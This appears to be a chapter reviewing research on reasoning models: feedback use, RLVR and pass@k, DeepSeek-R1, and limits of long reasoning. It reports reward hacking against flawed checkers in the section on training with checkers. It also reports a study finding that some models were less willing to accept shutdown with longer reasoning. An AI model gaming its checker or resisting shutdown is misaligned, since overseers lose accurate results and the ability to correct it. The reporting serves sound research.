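A solver also has to act on what a checker finds. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this under unusually good conditions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake. Software removed the final answer from the explanation, and the model could try again up to ten times.

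Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. On the AIME mathematics exam, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by following all the correct feedback. The researchers used another model to sort the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the benchmark, 63% to 100% of these errors came from failing to follow clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest came from poor feedback.

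Models often repeated answers that had already been rejected. On multiple-choice questions with four options, ruling out each rejected option would guarantee the right answer by the fourth try, yet the models often kept choosing the same one or two. Accuracy improved when software discarded answers that a model had already tried, but it still fell short of the maximum possible. Researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, so the cause remains unknown.

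The best models of 2026 do much better, at least on simpler tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met strict rules, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of texts that met all the rules.

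| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat a Qwen model four times as large on two of the three kinds of task. Llama also kept a large lead over three rival models when it started from the same draft as they did.

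In 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Deleting the earlier conversation made two of the models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to stop repeating themselves on their next try, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. The strongest models scored nearly perfectly, so failure to use feedback is not inevitable, but they may not do as well with criticism of a difficult proof, where understanding the feedback is part of the problem.

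### How training exploits a flawed checker

Training against a checker reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes. Suppose a model can write either careful or polished proofs. Careful proofs are right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts only the right ones. Polished proofs are always wrong, but the checker accepts half of them. If each accepted proof earns a reward of 1, training will push the model from careful proofs towards polished ones, raising its average reward from 0.3 to 0.5 while its accuracy falls from 30% to zero. Researchers call this reward hacking.

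The loophole that Shao and colleagues closed with a meta-verifier was of this kind. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, found another while training a checker for answers to everyday questions. About 87% of the answers in their data were correct. When reinforcement learning rewarded the checker only for labelling sentences correctly, it became worse at finding the wrong ones, probably because it could earn most of the reward by calling nearly everything correct. An extra reward for catching errors reversed the decline.

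Even without training, picking the best of many answers can favor wrong answers that the checker mistakes for right ones. Song and colleagues had models compare answers in knockout rounds. The gain generally shrank from one round to the next because the remaining wrong answers were increasingly ones the checker misjudged.

Adding more judgements reduces random errors but not errors that the judges share. In the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's own checkers estimated its score at about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models. Both estimates were two points too high, entirely because they overrated the system's work on the two problems it had failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The error did little harm in a contest, but a model trained for long against the same checkers could learn to produce more proofs of the kind they overrate.

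### Work that has no automatic check

No program can settle whether an essay, a plan or a research judgement is good. Davidson and colleagues note that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, so there is probably some gap between judging and producing this kind of work too. The gap is hard to measure because writing quality has no objective standard.

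Even factual answers are difficult to check when the sources are imperfect. Ma and colleagues give the example of the claim that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, which seems to agree with a document that gives 1949 as the year of publication, but he wrote the book earlier. Their checker first compares each sentence of an answer with the documents and then reasons about whether it is true. Its F1 score for finding wrong sentences was only about 0.34, where 1 means flagging every wrong sentence and no others. Even so, using this weak checker in training improved the correctness of another model's answers by up to 30%.

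People can provide some of the feedback that an automatic check would. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. In realistic conversations, a large model fixed 70% of problems without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. Much of the benefit may come from learning what the user wanted, which self-review could not reveal.

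Research is harder to judge because experts can disagree. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their unpublished work as a test for AI systems. Aletheia scored six, counting each proof that a majority of assessors accepted. Research plans are even harder to judge than proofs, which have a fixed standard of correctness. A plan's value may take months or years to become clear, and nobody carries out the rejected plans, so a checker trained on the results would have few reliable grades to learn from.

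## Does training on reasoning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning makes models far more likely to solve a reasoning problem on the first try. In most tests on small open models, however, the model could already solve nearly all the same problems before training, given enough attempts. Some training methods seem to let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before even with many attempts, usually with the help of solutions from a stronger model. There is little public evidence about the largest models.

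### How DeepSeek trained R1

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts questions, software checks its final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The software may compare a number with an answer key or run a program against tests. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known case with a published method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) started from a base model with 671 billion weights and trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone.

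For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The researchers did not use a language model as a judge here, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compared each answer with the others in its group:

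A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two safeguards limit how much a single update can change the model and how far the model can differ from a recent copy of itself.

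Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces useless steps in a successful attempt.

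R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model also increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training.

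R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final R1, the team added thousands of readable examples, further fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, barely more than R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning alone had produced nearly all the gain in mathematics.

Guo and colleagues credit part of this success to the base model, which was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning therefore had plenty of existing reasoning to select from, and may not have created new abilities.

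### The curves that cross

Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Their mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They used six benchmarks, with k up to 1,024 on some, including AIME, and up to 128 on others.

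The trained models were ahead with one try, but their scores rose more slowly as the number of tries increased. The base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead with 128 tries. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

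In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives its scores, in percent, on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
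| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled pass@1 on the Omni-MATH problems, but the model lost about 43 of the problems that it could previously solve within 256 tries. This loss did not occur with every training algorithm. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on these problems, though none beat it by as much as one point.

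The narrowing may be partly due to repeated training on the same problems. At the stated batch size, 450 steps would take the model through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its own set 1.6 times.

A made-up benchmark shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a success rate of 0.5 on 60% of the problems, 0.02 on another 30%, and zero on the rest. Training raises the first rate to 0.95 and lowers the second to zero.

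| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 57% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | 79% | 60% |
| 200 | 89% | 60% |

A user who asks each question once will much prefer the trained model, but one who can check 200 answers per question will do better with the base model.

The trained model may still be able to solve the harder problems, but only rarely. If its success rate on them had fallen to 0.001 rather than zero, its score at 200 tries would be 65%, and it would need about 4,000 tries to match the base model's 89%. A curve that ends at 200 or even 1,024 tries therefore cannot show whether training has eliminated correct solutions or only made them rarer.

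Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

The solutions were not new either. The researchers measured the probability the base model gave each token of the trained model's answers, and these answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. This test used only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

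### Why hard problems teach so little

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is zero and so equals the group's mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, however many tokens it spent answering.

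When a model answers a question 16 times, all 16 answers are almost never wrong if its success rate is 0.5. They are all wrong 72% of the time at a success rate of 0.02, and 98% of the time at 0.001. Because training learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, it gets the least information from problems just beyond the model's abilities, which are the ones the model would have to learn from to extend those abilities. Training also learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right, but those problems need no further work.

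Training can lower success rates on hard problems, as well as fail to raise them, because all problems share the same weights. Training that favours the usual route on common problems can make unusual routes rarer everywhere, including on hard problems that need them. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, traced part of this effect to words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". A base model often gives these words a low probability, but they can start a new line of reasoning. When they appear in failed answers, GRPO penalises them, and over time they disappear from the places where they were unlikely but useful.

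Making all the model's choices more random did not help, because it also encouraged words that made no sense in context, and training collapsed sooner. Huang and colleagues instead protected only the unlikely words that were plausible in context. With this method, training a 32-billion-weight model stayed stable for about 3,000 steps, and a 14-billion-weight model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points more than with the best earlier method. Because these scores are average accuracies, they show that the model became more reliable, but not whether it could solve problems that were previously beyond it.

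Loss of variety cannot fully explain why a trained model's pass@k can fall below the base model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower.

A low starting score does not always prevent learning. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to sort words alphabetically. Ordinary GRPO raised its success rate from 1.3% to 53.3%. The lists had three to ten words, so early successes on short lists may have taught the model a method that also worked on long ones.

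They also trained a model on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems, and only 3% of its programs were valid Q. GRPO raised the share of valid programs to 89% but the success rate to only 5%.

Agashe and colleagues then placed two worked examples before half the training questions and gradually phased them out. The trained model's success rate reached 26.3% on the final test, which included no examples. The untrained model reached only 0.4% even when shown examples, so training had taught the model something that prompting alone could not bring out. During training, the model also received partial credit for each test its program passed, so it could learn before it had solved a whole problem. But they report no scores for the untrained model with many attempts per problem, so it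 may already have been able to find some of these solutions.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because with a thousand tries at each problem on an exam such as AIME, some of the model's right answers may be lucky guesses.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a measure they called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer as correct only if its chain of thought is also accurate and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each chain several times.

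On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has more physics problems and less uniform answers than the data used to train DAPO-Qwen-32B.

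Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, and the model writes sound chains a fifth of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound chains score above this on average and unsound ones below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails if a flawed habit produces right answers on the training problems. Late in Wen and colleagues' own training run, a substantial share of the right answers to easy questions still came from flawed reasoning.

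The AIME result is a serious objection to using pass@k alone for mathematics, but it depends on the accuracy of the judge, an 8-billion-weight model that writes long, explicit chains of reasoning. Such a model may mark down a short solution that skips steps, even if the solution is sound. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on some of the hardest problems by hand and found it reliable.

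However, Yue and colleagues read the chains of reasoning and found that the base model was not only guessing. They examined GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound chain. On the hardest AIME problems, it had a sound chain for five of the six that they could judge. Both checks covered few problems.

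Programming is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found crossing curves on programming problems too. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study reporting that another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, kept its lead over its starting model on recent programming problems. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' success on AIME, but they cannot explain the whole pattern.

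### Longer and staged training

Most of these experiments trained a model briefly on one kind of task. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer, reported new reasoning patterns. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier studies had stopped before real exploration began, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, more training made the narrowing worse. Both findings could be true if longer training helps only when the training problems are varied enough.

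In June 2026, Cai and colleagues trained a model in three rounds. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the researchers trained the weaker model on them before applying reinforcement learning. Before each new round, they measured its abilities again and chose harder problems.

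They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on MATH500 and two years of AIME. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the models together had failed 538 problems within 256 tries. After training, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others, which left 350 unsolved.

This is the clearest evidence here that a training process can extend what a model can solve, but it is partly distillation because the models learn from a teacher's solutions. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one try and 16.7% with 256, even though Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge competition mathematics. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem could have hidden abilities the models already had. Ordinary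 reinforcement learning does not always reduce what a model can solve. It raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the staged method did.

### Sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely answers more likely, a base model should be able to get some of the same benefit without training. In the made-up benchmark above, the base model gives the right answer half the time on 60% of the problems. If its wrong answers are scattered, a majority vote among many samples will get nearly all of those problems right. The vote will fail on the problems with a success rate of 0.02 if some wrong answer is more common than the right one. It therefore scores about 60%, compared with 57% for a single answer from the trained model. Training has in effect stored the result of the vote in the weights, so the trained model needs only one sample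 to score nearly as well.

Training uses a checker that can identify correct answers, which a vote lacks, so it can reinforce a rare success until it becomes the usual response, even if a wrong answer was more common at first. This works only for kinds of problems that have such a checker, and only if the model produces a correct answer to reinforce.

### What distillation adds

In distillation, a student model can learn from the teacher's solutions to problems on which all its own attempts would fail. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested.

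After distillation, the student can do things it couldn't do before, and the change is stored permanently in its weights. This doesn't explain how the first teacher gained the ability. R1 came from a base model with nearly a hundred times as many weights as this student, so distillation may have passed on what the base model had learned from its training text, what reinforcement learning had added, or both.

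The word "base" is similarly uncertain. DeepSeek's base model was trained on web data that included answers from OpenAI's models, which amounts to a small degree of accidental distillation. When a recent base model can already produce a solution, it did not necessarily learn it from human text.

### Do the findings carry over to the largest models?

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this training use models with at most 32 billion weights, because larger ones cost too much. R1-Zero is about twenty times that size, but Guo and colleagues' main results compare its accuracy with the base model's on single tries, not over many tries (large k). The leading American companies generally don't release their base models, so outside researchers cannot plot how those models' accuracy changes with k.

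The size of the base model could affect the answer in either direction. A larger model solves more problems at least occasionally, so fewer groups of sampled answers are entirely wrong and training has more correct answers to learn from. But it also has more existing abilities for training to bring out, so even a very large improvement could mostly come from using those abilities more reliably.

Frontier training may also differ from the experiments above, in which the model usually writes one answer and receives one reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might discover more if they could act repeatedly in an environment, see the results and revise. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have discovered new strategies in games such as Go, but they could start from random play because they had few moves to choose from. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts,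 so it needs its earlier training to produce anything worth rewarding, but that training also keeps it close to what it already knows. The results from small models show a limit of particular training methods, which other forms of reinforcement learning may not share.

### Does success at large k count as ability?

Pass@k scores at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each question, show what it could do with a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer. Most everyday questions have no such checker, so the trained model is more capable in practice, even if the base model scores higher at large k.

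Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do some of the time can also let it complete longer tasks that it would otherwise almost never finish. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each of which has to be right, and nobody can check them along the way. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million tries. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in about 36% of tries.

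## When does longer reasoning stop helping or make answers worse?

Longer reasoning stops helping when a task needs more exact steps than a model can carry out without a mistake. On some easy questions it lowers accuracy, because the model starts to use irrelevant details. Since 2025 researchers have debated whether failures on long tasks mean that models cannot reason, and later tests suggest that many of these failures come from small errors adding up.

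### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They wanted tasks that they could make harder without changing the rules, and in which a program could check every move. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of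 blocks. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model built on the same base.

On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a somewhat higher difficulty.

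Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. The length of the solution also did not explain which puzzles they could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from.

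Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the researchers counted failures on such puzzles against the models. That objection was right, and the revised Apple paper leaves those puzzles out.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they expected to. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, so the token limit explains little of it. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of tokens.

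When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution, several models used under 5,000 tokens to write one that worked for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials. The program is also a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, and Shojaee and colleagues compare using one to taking an integration exam with software. Still, a model that can write the program has some knowledge of the method, so its failure to list the moves needs another explanation.

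Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that output length would not limit the model, and started each request where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

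A puzzle's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, so the solution is long but repetitive. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which leave very few safe moves.

Newer models get further before they fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to level 6, while most of the others began to fail at level 3. No model was best on every puzzle, and every model failed at the highest levels of some puzzles.

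### How small errors can look like a collapse

Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on shortcuts instead of following a method. But accuracy would also drop suddenly if a model followed the right method with a small, constant error rate, because each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 0.5% of moves wrong has an 86% chance of a perfect solution with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten.

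A constant error rate does not fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with the usual randomness. So the errors did not come mainly from unlucky random choices.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this better. It proposes that a model attends slightly to irrelevant earlier tokens. The resulting small deviations add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The deviations are correlated because the same imperfect weights process similar tokens repeatedly.

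Their formula for accuracy has two parameters. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with independent errors, with both set to give 63% accuracy at the same length.

| Length of task | Accumulating deviations | Independent errors |
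|---|---|---|
| Half | 98% | 80% |
| Reference length | 63% | 63% |
| Double | 22% | 40% |
| Four times | 6% | 16% |

When deviations accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, much like the collapse in the Apple paper. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi test, they gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move and labelled the disks in random order so that memorised solutions would not help. Accuracy fell along the predicted curve.

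The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted again when the prompt specified one method. The fit shows that performance can collapse even when a model has correctly worked out what to do, but it does not prove that attention causes the errors.

If errors in carrying out the steps are the main problem, error correction should solve it, and in one experiment it did. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call produced a single move. The system discarded responses that showed signs of error and sampled more answers until one led by a set number of votes.

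If votes are independent and each is right 99% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead means a wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The system then has about a 99% chance of making all million moves without an error. But people had divided the task into single moves, and voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. The experiment shows that models can be made reliable on long tasks of this kind, but it provides little evidence about problems where nobody knows the steps.

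### Questions that get harder with more thought

Longer reasoning can also make a model do worse, even on trivial questions. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found no such effect on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they wrote questions to provoke it. One kind asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but includes irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In many of the reasoning chains, the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

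OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, but familiar wording misled it. One question describes the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday, and then asks only how many rooms there are. o3 tended to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. It did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, which made the paradox harder to recognise.

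Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Claude's answers often included doubt about whether the reluctance they described was real. These results are a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, but they aren't evidence that reasoning generally makes models less safe, because most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

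Reasoning can also keep a model from getting information it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that reasoned through a calculation and got it wrong when they should have run code. Others decided that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it. More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it can lower accuracy on questions that depend on such facts.

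In the worst cases, a model gets stuck repeating itself. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi in which the first and second disks may each move only once. This is impossible, because once the smallest disk has made its only move to the last peg, no other disk can go under it. The model's output suggested that the puzzle was impossible, but then repeated over and over that the model might be missing a key insight.

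### Why long chains and wrong answers go together

Wrong answers tend to have longer chains of thought than right ones, but this can happen simply because models write more on hard problems. In the following made-up example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

| Questions | Right with a short chain | Right with a long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
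| Hard | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All | 83 of 100 (83%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Long chains improve accuracy on both kinds of question, but they look much worse overall because the model uses them mostly on hard questions. Real data have the same pattern. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a large set of mathematics problems, solutions to problems rated 6.5 to 7 for difficulty were 15% longer than solutions to those rated 4 to 4.5. *PaperArena* (2025), a test of agents that answer questions about scientific papers, found that agents took more reasoning steps on harder tasks and were still less accurate on them.

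Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Every question therefore contributed equally to the shortest and longest groups, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Longer answers were also less accurate on BBEH's zebra puzzles.

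Even this comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect. A reasoning chain may get longer because the model has already made a mistake and run into a contradiction, and the longest chains on the zebra puzzles were full of second-guessing. A better test is to ask the model for more or less reasoning. When Gema and colleagues did that, R1's large drop on the counting questions did not appear, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on zebra puzzles rose, fell and then recovered. Claude still lost accuracy on the counting questions, so the extra reasoning probably did cause those losses.

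The same caution applies to the idea of a best length for each problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1's accuracy on a given problem rose with the length of its chain up to a point, which differed between problems, and fell considerably for very long chains. The researchers also measured "rumination", in which the model keeps returning to the same ideas in nearly the same words, and found some evidence that it was more common in wrong answers. Cutting a chain off at its best length would help only if a longer chain spoils answers that a shorter one would have got right.

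Training can change how longer reasoning affects a model's accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that, on questions about sound recordings, an untrained model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, and penalised overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

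Penalising length alone is risky. Wang and colleagues found that models could earn more reward by writing less and less until they were reciting memorised answers. They therefore trained a separate model to score how concise a solution was, and rewarded conciseness only when the answer was right. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this shortened a small Qwen model's answers by 19.9% and improved its accuracy by 8.1%.

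### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has long argued that a model which writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each step has an independent chance e of a mistake, and no mistake is ever repaired, then the chance of getting through n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

The table shows how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to 50% or 80%.

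| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if mistakes stay uncorrected. If a model with a 1% error rate per step corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it can take 693 steps instead of 69 before the chance of a lasting error reaches 50%. If its checking also spoils one correct step in a thousand, it can take only about 350.

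Treating each token as a step exaggerates the problem too. Lawsen notes that at 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer would have less than a 37% chance of being perfect. But many tokens could be different without affecting the result, and a model can find and correct its mistakes. A model that gives the right answer 80% of the time after 10,000 tokens makes an uncorrected error that ruins the answer only about once every 45,000 tokens.

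Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for task length. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete, so an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step, which would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, raises that length from 69 steps to 138. They measured how well models carry out a plan by supplying the plan and all the necessary knowledge.

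They also found that errors are not independent, which makes the problem worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the text so far contained their earlier mistakes, and larger models had the same weakness. Reasoning before each answer reduced it and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. In this setting, extended reasoning partly remedies compounding errors, although it also produces more text in which errors can occur.

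### How long a task can agents finish?

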